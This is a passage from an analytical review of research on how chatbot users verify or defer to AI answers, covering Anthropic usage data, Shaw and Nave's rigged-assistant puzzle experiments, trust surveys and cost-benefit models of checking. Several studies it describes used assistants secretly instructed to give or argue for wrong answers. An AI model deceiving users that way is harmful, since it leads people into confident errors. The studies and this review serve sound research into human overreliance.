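| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
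| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users gave more instructions and asked for more revisions when Claude was making something, but they questioned it less. Fact-checking was about 40% less common, although it was rare in either case.

Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may think that work that looks finished doesn't need checking. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less for a web page design than for a legal analysis. Or users may check artifacts elsewhere, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The first explanation would worry anyone who relies on users to catch errors, while the third might mean that artifacts get more checking than other answers. The index's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic could test them by presenting the same content as a finished document and as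 plain chat text, and recording what users do with each.

### What chat records leave out

Measures based on chat text have a serious problem because they miss the checks that users make outside the chat. Liu and colleagues also recorded the task page, where their less reliant participants read the instructions and corrected what they had pasted. A chat transcript would leave out this work but include objections from participants whom the chatbot then persuaded. A reader looking for signs of skill could easily count those objections as questioning the AI's reasoning. Anthropic's index also has no answer key, so it can't show whether the users who questioned Claude ended up with fewer errors.

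The index also counts conversations, not people. Fact-checking in 8.7% of conversations could mean that about one user in eleven checks every time, or that every user checks about one conversation in eleven. The published figures fit both, and a deployer would need to respond very differently to each.

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how what users type relates to how conversations turn out. They used AI models to rate each user's skill and look for failures in public ChatGPT transcripts from 2023 to 2025. Passive acceptance was the strongest marker of low skill. Failures were more common in the conversations rated most skilled than in those rated least skilled (64% against 24%), partly because the tasks were harder. But fewer of those failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well when it hadn't (22% against 86%).

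The contrast is smaller than it looks, since multiplying the two sets of figures gives invisible failures in about 14% of the most skilled conversations and 21% of the least skilled. The skill ratings also overlap with the result, because users who object to a bad answer are rated as more skilled, and their objection makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that the link remained after they allowed for task complexity and conversation length, but this doesn't remove the overlap. Like Anthropic, they rated transcripts, so they can't tell whether the same person was passive every time.

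Following users over time would help, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it planned to compare new users with experienced ones. A month later, its Economic Index report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) made a related comparison. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated more than newer users and were less likely to hand over a task outright. Their conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or three to four points after adjusting for differences such as the type of task.

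Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, so an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed could have counted as a success. The comparison also looked at different people at one point in time, and the experienced group didn't include those who had tried Claude and given up. The experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, or they may have been more skilled from the start. The report has no figures for fact-checking, and the higher rate of iteration can't substitute for them, because users making artifacts iterated more but checked less.

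## Which people follow an answer that is wrong?

People who trust AI more are more likely to follow its wrong answers. Trust was the trait most consistently linked to following them in Shaw and Nave's experiments, which gave people reasoning puzzles and an assistant that was secretly wrong half the time. People who enjoy effortful thinking asked the assistant less often in one experiment, but those who did ask followed it about as readily as anyone else. Higher intelligence helped people resist wrong answers in that experiment but made no clear difference in the next. The role of trust is less certain outside the laboratory. Pyae surveyed frequent chatbot users and found no link between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they said they checked them.

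### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Each participant got seven puzzles, all with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that took a little arithmetic.

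A chat window next to the puzzles ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it. If they asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants then typed whatever answer they liked.

In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant. The second group consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

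People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the assistant. Average confidence was 77.0% with the assistant and 65.3% without it. People whose assistant happened to be wrong more often were not significantly less confident.

The 79.8% rate at which participants followed wrong answers overstates how often the assistant changed someone's mind. People working alone got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them would have thought of the assistant's wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, although participants asked for it on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant had no effect when participants didn't consult it, every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer reduced the number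 of correct answers by about 27. Participants followed the assistant in about 80 of those 100 cases, so in roughly two thirds of those 80 they would probably have got the puzzle wrong without it.

Access to the assistant raised overall accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. By these figures, an assistant would need to be right only about 36% of the time to do more good than harm, if people used it the same way. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy.

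### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Study 2, everyone could use the assistant on six puzzles and worked alone on a seventh. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. The limit lowered accuracy on the solo puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. People with the limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for people without it.

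The time limit seems to have impaired people's ability to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, people under time pressure overrode wrong advice and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual. They overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points more than usual.

Shaw and Nave also divided participants by how often they used the assistant. They called the 315 people who consulted it at least twice AI-Users, and the 170 who consulted it once or never Independents. Without a time limit, AI-Users solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. Independents solved 51.5%. With a time limit, AI-Users did better than Independents, averaging about 42% compared with 34%, even though the assistant was sometimes wrong.

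Shaw and Nave's Independents hardly ever saw the assistant's answers, so they had almost nothing to verify, and their accuracy was about the same as that of people working alone. This makes them different from the careful reviewers in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026), which introduces the research by dividing AI users into those who review AI answers carefully and those who routinely outsource their thinking. It is unknown how Independents would treat an answer that appeared without their asking, as AI summaries do above search results.

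Study 3 tested whether people resist wrong answers when they have a reason to be careful. Of 450 people recruited online, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other 212 got neither pay nor feedback. Pay and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%, so even people who had both still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Pay and feedback also raised the share of right answers that people followed from 87.6% to 92.2%, which means participants became more selective, not just more suspicious.

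The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in Study 3.

| | Working alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved performance in every condition, including on the puzzle people solved alone. Compared with working alone, a wrong assistant lowered performance by 11.7 points in the group without pay or feedback and by 18.7 points in the group with both. The solo figures rest on one puzzle per person, so the increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. More careful people override more wrong answers, but they would also have got more right alone, so they have more to lose by following the assistant. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

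### Trust, need for cognition and intelligence

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Study 1 also measured the need for closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity.

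| Higher score on | Consulting the assistant, Study 1 | Consulting the assistant, Study 2 | Following it once consulted, Study 1 | Following it once consulted, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | More | More | More | More |
| Need for cognition | Less | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Fluid intelligence | No clear link | No clear link | Less | No clear link |
| Need for closure | No clear link | Not measured | More | Not measured |

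In Study 1, a participant one standard deviation more trusting than another had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after requesting it. Trust also predicted following wrong answers in Study 2 and in the pooled data.

Need for cognition seems to affect whether people consult the assistant in the first place. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition did better on puzzles where the assistant was wrong, apparently because they consulted it less. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably more likely to override it. In Study 2, the link with consulting was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also report a highly significant difference in need for cognition between AI-Users and Independents. That comparison deserves less weight because its statistics imply more than 2,000 independent observations from 485 people, so it seems to count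 each person several times.

In Study 1, the odds of following a wrong answer fell by about three quarters for each standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence. Study 2 found no detectable link between fluid intelligence and following answers, but its analysis combined right and wrong answers, so this is not quite a failed replication. More intelligent people should follow right answers and override wrong ones, and these tendencies could partly cancel out in a combined analysis.

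Shaw and Nave state in their abstract that people with lower need for cognition and lower fluid intelligence surrendered more. This claim rests on the pooled data, where people higher in each trait were more likely to override a wrong answer and solve the puzzle. Pooling adds participants, which makes weak links easier to detect. But the analysis compares people who followed the wrong answer with people who overrode it and solved the puzzle, so it also measures puzzle-solving skill. Someone who rightly distrusts the assistant but can't do the arithmetic isn't counted in the second group.

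Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the link between trust and following the answers could partly reflect the effect of following on trust. Yazan and colleagues' quiz has the same weakness.

Need for cognition did predict resistance in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which an assistant argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in a short conversation. Across three of the experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about four percentage points less likely to end up agreeing with the assistant. This effect is small and narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of traits tested (p = 0.054), although the link with changes in confidence remained significant. Arguing with an assistant may also take more effort than reading its answer, which would make need for cognition matter more.

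People's confidence in their own answer seems to have mattered more. The researchers estimate that an assistant arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who began with the right answer and were 50% confident in it, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. This is discouraging because people mostly consult chatbots when they are unsure.

### Does following a wrong answer amount to surrender?

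Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender by a lack of scrutiny, but they inferred scrutiny from the final answer rather than measuring it. When people consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people overrode the assistant and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, they overrode it and were still wrong. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with Claude's help, calls the distinction between surrender and offloading "conceptually sharp and empirically operationalizable". The concept may be sharp, but the final answer is only a rough measure of scrutiny.

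Suppose someone wrongly works out that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the assistant as a precaution, and reads "10 cents". They have checked the assistant's answer against their own, but this didn't catch the error. Shaw and Nave's method counts this as surrender. The method covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out a person who pastes in a right answer without reading the explanation. And people who override the assistant by doing the arithmetic themselves haven't offloaded much. Recording what participants worked out before they opened the chat would help separate these cases.

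The choice of puzzles matters too. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the Cognitive Reflection Test captures one specific form of thinking and that other tasks need testing. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw stressed that the puzzles are simple and that a little checking would have shown people whether the assistant was right. This makes it more striking that so few people checked. But that ease helps only someone who suspects an error, and the puzzles' designers chose wrong answers that feel right. A court case invented by a chatbot may arouse more suspicion and be harder to check.

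Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments also had only one way to check an answer, which was to solve the puzzle themselves. Those online were told not to use outside aids, and those in the laboratory sat in private cubicles with standard computers. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, most people looked something up on the web. Some of them might have looked like accepters in Shaw and Nave's experiments because they could not look things up as they usually do.

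### When deferring makes sense

The assistant in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong half the time, unlike the ones people know. The researchers needed hidden instructions to produce these errors, and they did not warn participants. If ChatGPT had handled someone's arithmetic well for a year, they could reasonably expect it to do so again. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it as rational to rely more on an AI that one judges to be more accurate, but notes that these judgements often lag behind the AI's real performance.

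*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives another reason why following a wrong answer can look more careless than it is. Drawing on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, it separates first-order decisions, such as which path to take at a fork, from second-order decisions about how to choose, such as asking a guide. People often make second-order decisions in advance to save effort later. Someone who tests a chatbot on fifty currency conversions and then relies on it for later ones has made a second-order decision.

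Shaw and Nave accept much of this. In their paper, they call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational" and possibly optimal where the AI is statistically better than the person. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Nave said that surrendering makes sense if the AI is right, "and many times it is". He also argued that policy should not interfere with people who are happy to surrender and take responsibility for the result.

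They worry that people may defer without noticing. Shaw described a gradual process in which people come to trust an assistant on structured work such as coding, then rely on it for things it does less well, such as mental health advice. This is plausible, but each participant attended only one session, so the experiments couldn't test it.

Deference is harder to defend in Study 3, where people in the feedback group learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They could have discovered that the assistant was unreliable, yet they still followed 57.7% of its wrong answers. But each person faced only about three puzzles on which the assistant was set to be wrong, and may not have consulted it on all of them, so they had little evidence to weigh against months of good experience.

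Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible deference by making the AI's advice almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, where people were not paid for accuracy, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

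These results support Shaw and Nave's finding that people can become more confident and less accurate at the same time. They also show that the effect doesn't depend on trick puzzles or on people asking for advice. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically, so participants couldn't avoid the assistant as Shaw and Nave's Independents had. With the advice displayed, the share of "I don't know" answers among unpaid participants fell from 35% to 1%.

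But following bad advice was not necessarily unreasonable, because participants couldn't see that it was bad. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that failed on these questions. Three stronger models they tested failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so a person used to one of those models had some reason to expect good answers. Participants' high confidence is harder to justify, unless they had reason to think a chatbot would know the colour of a cartoon turtle.

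It is also unclear which features of an assistant make people defer to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave didn't test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender. Yazan and colleagues' results for the warm chatbot suggest that such cues could contribute.

### Why Pyae found no link between trust and checking

Pyae found no clear link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them, though one would expect trusting people to check less if trust makes people follow wrong answers. Pyae asked the 153 people in the survey how far they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second. The correlation between them was 0.01, where 0 means no linear link and -1 a perfect inverse one. The confidence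 interval ran from -0.15 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a weak inverse link but not with a moderate or strong one.

Pyae concludes that many users check answers routinely and can do so while trusting the chatbot. Some respondents described doing both, including one who usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data but added, "I always check the response." When Pyae asked which outputs people always verify, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

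The result depends somewhat on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten scaled questions. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout appears both trusting and careful, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five people, the correlation was -0.12, still not significant (p = 0.14), and the interval extended to -0.28.

Single questions are also noisy measures. If only half the variation in answers to each question reflected real differences in trust or checking, a true correlation of -0.30 would appear as about -0.15, at the edge of Pyae's original interval. Pyae acknowledges that such noise tends to hide a link.

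Still, noise is unlikely to explain all of the conflict with Yazan and colleagues, who found a very strong link between trust and checking. A more important difference is that they recorded what people did, while Pyae asked people what they did. People who know they should check may say they do, however much they trust the chatbot, just as they seem to overstate how often they click on sources.

The timing of the trust questions could explain some of the remaining difference between the experiments and the surveys. In the experiments, people rated their trust just after a task in which half of the assistant's answers were wrong, so those who checked had usually found errors. In everyday use, most checks probably confirm the answer, and checking may raise trust as often as it lowers it. Experiments could therefore show a strong inverse link between trust and checking, and surveys none, even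 if trust had the same effect on checking in both. Measuring trust several days before an experiment with planted errors would test this.

Shaw and Nave's results conflict less directly with Pyae's, because they concern following an answer. A person can check an answer and then follow it, or follow an assistant they distrust. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated the reliability of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row at 2.5 out of 7, yet still adopted its answer on 61% of the final questions. They had begun those questions with little confidence in their own answers, so they may have thought a poor assistant was better than guessing.

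Pyae's result may also reflect the sample, which was recruited through technology-oriented online communities. About 70% of the respondents were students, three quarters were in computing or engineering, and two thirds used a chatbot every day. For many of them, checking may have become a habit that no longer depends on trust. Pyae also found no link between trust and checking among self-rated beginners, but with only about 41 of them, the study could have detected only a fairly strong link.

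The evidence that trust leads people to follow wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that trust stops them checking. Pyae's survey is a reason not to assume that trusting users never check, but it is too weak to outweigh evidence from recorded behaviour.

### Age, experience and AI literacy

These studies offer little evidence about age. Shaw and Nave list it as a question for later research, along with gender, personality, neurotypicality and technological ability. At least 81% of Pyae's respondents were under 35, so there were too few older people for a useful comparison.

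Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 article by Tully, Longoni and Appel, whose title states that lower AI literacy predicts greater receptivity to AI. People who know less about AI may therefore consult it more and come across more of its errors. But being open to AI is different from accepting a particular wrong answer, which had no clear link with AI literacy in Yazan and colleagues' quiz. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that self-rated knowledge of a subject didn't help people resist an assistant's arguments either.

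Experience with an assistant seems to help only when people find out that it was wrong. In another of that paper's experiments, participants had four conversations with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. In a fifth, the assistant argued against a correct answer that they had given and felt very sure of. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 38% of participants and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 67% and 21%. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant but made them more likely to accept the good one's first error.

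## When does the same person check, and when not?

People check an answer more when a mistake would have serious consequences, when checking is easy, or when the answer conflicts with what they already believe. Much of this is sensible, because checking takes time and most answers are right. Selective checking works badly when people misjudge how often the assistant is wrong, or when someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake.

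### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of verifying an AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against what they gain by being right. If the effort isn't worth it, they go along with the AI. Expressed in money, a check pays when

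error rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

The loss is the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, a check exposes 70% of errors, and a wrong answer costs $100. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.70 × $100 = $1.40. If the check takes three minutes and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs $1.50, so it isn't worth making. If a wrong answer would cost $10,000, the same check is worth $140.

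The rule can make similar people behave very differently. At the $100 loss, someone who catches 80% of errors gains $1.60 from a $1.50 check and should always make it, while someone who catches 70% should never check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves this more generally for a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result: arbitrarily small differences in checking skill can change the worker's best choice. The split in Yazan and colleagues' quiz could also have arisen this way, without two types of user.

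Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. People followed more of its wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones, where checking took less effort. In the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced over-reliance, but written directions such as "left, up, right" did not, presumably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. When the highlighting turned blue wherever the route went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

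In some of these results, people may have checked and missed the error rather than chosen not to check, since a large maze is also easier to get wrong. The test of stakes gives more direct evidence that people choose whether to check. In that test, 114 people each solved half their mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per maze and the other half for $0.50, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

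### Why better assistants get less checking

As an assistant improves, each check is less likely to find an error. The table shows, for different error rates, the value of a check that catches 70% of errors.

| Error rate | If an error costs $100 | If an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.00 | $700 |
| 3% | $2.10 | $210 |
| 2% | $1.40 | $140 |
| 0.2% | $0.14 | $14 |

If checking an answer costs $1.50 and missing an error costs $100, users should stop checking when the error rate falls below about 2.1%. The remaining errors still cost $100 each, but users no longer check for them.

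Making an assistant more accurate can increase the number of errors that get through, because users may stop checking its answers. Suppose an assistant with a 3% error rate gives 1,000 answers. Users check them all and catch 21 of the 30 errors, so nine get through. This costs them $900 in losses and $1,500 in checking. If the error rate then falls to 2% and users stop checking, all 20 errors get through, at a cost of $2,000. The users are $400 better off, but more than twice as many errors reach the finished work.

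In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a person should spend checking an answer. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Each extra minute of checking is less likely than the last to reveal an error, so the best policy is to check until the chance of letting one through falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

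A person should check for 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 12 minutes if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, about four if it is wrong 2% of the time, and none if it is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. In both of the first two cases, 0.85% of the work still goes out with an error. Lijo concludes that a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors in it. Errors fall only once the assistant's own error rate is below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

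### When users don't know the error rate

These calculations assume that users know how often the assistant is wrong. In practice they have to estimate this from experience, which is hard when errors are rare. Someone who perfectly checks 50 answers from an assistant with a 2% error rate has a 36% chance of finding no errors. A user who checks 50 currency conversions and finds no errors can only rule out an error rate above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that a user would need 352 checks in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task, to show that an assistant is below the 0.85% threshold. Few people will have done that many before they stop checking.

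Users lose more time by overestimating an assistant than by underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A person who believes it is ten times the true value loses only seven minutes. These figures assume a true error rate above 8.5%, so that even the person who underestimates it does some checking.

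Lijo tested how the expected error rate affects checking, but used an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received a series of short briefs, each with nine figures to check. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

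Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar result in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a model in which workers divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint performance. If they overrate it, they can withdraw effort so quickly as the AI improves that joint performance falls. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. Like Lijo's calculations, the model shows what could happen under certain assumptions, not how often it does.

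### Why people miss rare errors

Users may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, also occurs among trained radiologists and airport screeners and has proved hard to reduce.

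*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. The average effect was large, but smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

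*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this research to AI output and argues that verifying output can become more expensive when the output is highly accurate. In the earlier example, if the error rate fell from 2% to 0.2% and the catch rate from 70% to 50%, the value of a check against a $100 loss would fall from $1.40 to $0.10.

It is uncertain how far the effect carries over to chatbots. Checking an answer resembles searching an X-ray when a user proofreads a long report for one false figure, but not when they compare a single date with an encyclopedia. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how many errors the effect would make them miss.

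Experiments with AI advice give more direct evidence that people look less carefully when the advice is usually right. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a simulated model drew boxes around letters it had supposedly identified as targets. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters whose AI was only 75% accurate stayed more alert and improved with practice.

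However, people who check a good system less don't necessarily trust it too much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people relied more on more reliable systems, but the increase was smaller than the improvement justified. To identify complacency, researchers need to compare how much people check with how much checking would be worthwhile, which requires knowing the error rate and how serious an error would be.

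### What prompts a check in everyday use

Some users describe weighing how likely an error is and how much it would matter, though they don't multiply probabilities. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would matter more, if it seemed less logical, or if they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. A quarter of respondents said they considered the likely consequences of an error.

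The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, observed similar behaviour in interviews with people who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *Action, Ease & Personalization*). In the interviews, 27 people in the United States and 26 in India shared their screens for an hour and talked through what they were doing (CNTI, *About This Study*). Interviews like these show the range of habits but not how common each one is.

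None of the people interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* checked chatbot answers systematically. They tended to check when an answer contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. Some confirmed answers about legal rights with a government website or a law firm. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about.

Checking only the answers that look wrong can be an efficient policy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user suspects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The user then suspects 59 answers, ten of which are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer loses $100, checking a suspicious answer is worth almost $12, while checking any other answer is worth about $0.74. The user should therefore check the suspicious answers and accept the rest.

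But ten errors never arouse suspicion, and the checks catch only seven of the other ten. Users are especially likely to miss errors that match what they already believe or that concern subjects they know nothing about. The CNTI interviewees who noticed outdated answers did so because they already knew the topic well.

Sources can also reassure people who never open them. Most of CNTI's interviewees assumed that an answer accurately reflected the pages it cited. One said that "you can always double check if you want to" and saw this as a reason not to check. This seems at odds with the cost-benefit account, under which links should encourage checking by making it easier. The probable explanation is that links also make errors seem less likely.

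Researchers at Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative (GAIN) found the same reassurance in a separate study. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that all 20 of their interviewees preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, though they knew its answers were imperfect. They thought the convenience was worth it for most purposes, but still turned to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories. Many scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. One called trust "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

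That inference works only if the chatbot represents CNN correctly. CJR notes that in tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, chatbots misattributed quotations and invented links. So a familiar name is weak evidence until someone opens the source, and few people seem to. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants often agreed with answers without viewing the references, even on a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

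### Does checking fade with use?

Little is known about whether people check less after months with the same assistant. Ryser and colleagues call for longitudinal studies, which would follow the same users over time. The closest existing studies mostly measure trust rather than checking, and cover a single session or a few weeks.

Trust can rise quickly during a conversation. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each exchange. Trust rose mainly among people who started with low trust.

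Over longer periods, trust can rise or fall. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who learned about the coding assistant Copilot in a lecture and then used it for a project. About half trusted it more after the lecture. Of these, 49% trusted it still more after the project and 40% trusted it less. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers over two weeks and later rated some of them again. Most of the trust and accuracy ratings that changed went down. Some people had tried an answer in the meantime, for example by running the code, and found it less useful than it had seemed.

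Seeing a chatbot make an error doesn't always make people more careful. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but this hadn't put them off, and few could describe a specific case. About half of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. A single failure did change the behaviour of one user interviewed in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), who realised that they had forgotten how to do some coding because the model always did it, and deliberately cut back on using it.

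*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft medical records, found that those who had previously encountered errors checked more completely. On average, they verified about 70% of what the AI drafted. Encountering errors may make people more careful, or careful people may find more errors. In earlier experiments cited in *Check the box!*, people who encountered a system's errors in training verified more when they used it later, which supports the first explanation.

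The longest usage records are for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where users supervise actions instead of reading answers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Some of the experienced users may have been comfortable with this from the start. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, but Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it may have been reasonable to supervise it less.

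People may check less over time either because they have learned where an assistant is reliable or because they have stopped paying attention. If they have learned where it is reliable, they should check less on tasks where they have tested it, but still check unfamiliar ones and check more after an error. Inattentive users would check less on everything. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by recording checks for several months and occasionally introducing a new kind of task or a known error.

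### When accepting an answer is reasonable

Accepting the answer is usually the right decision for a film recommendation or a first draft that the user will rewrite. Even a fairly unreliable assistant can be worth following if errors do little harm and checking is slow. A user who accepts such answers and checks the ones about medicines or contracts is using their time well, even though some of the accepted answers will be wrong.

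Accepting an answer without checking it is harder to justify when people will reuse it. A wrong tax formula may cost $100 in one invoice but $100,000 in a spreadsheet that produces 1,000 invoices, and checking it takes three minutes either way. People who consider only the current task can easily miss the larger cost.

People may also skip a worthwhile check when someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose a mistake would cost an employer $10,000 but cost the employee only $100 in extra work. With a 2% error rate and a 70% catch rate, the check is worth $140 to the employer and $1.40 to the employee, so the employee sensibly skips it. Huang and colleagues show that access to AI can therefore make some workers less valuable to their institution, even if they are perfectly rational and judge the AI correctly.

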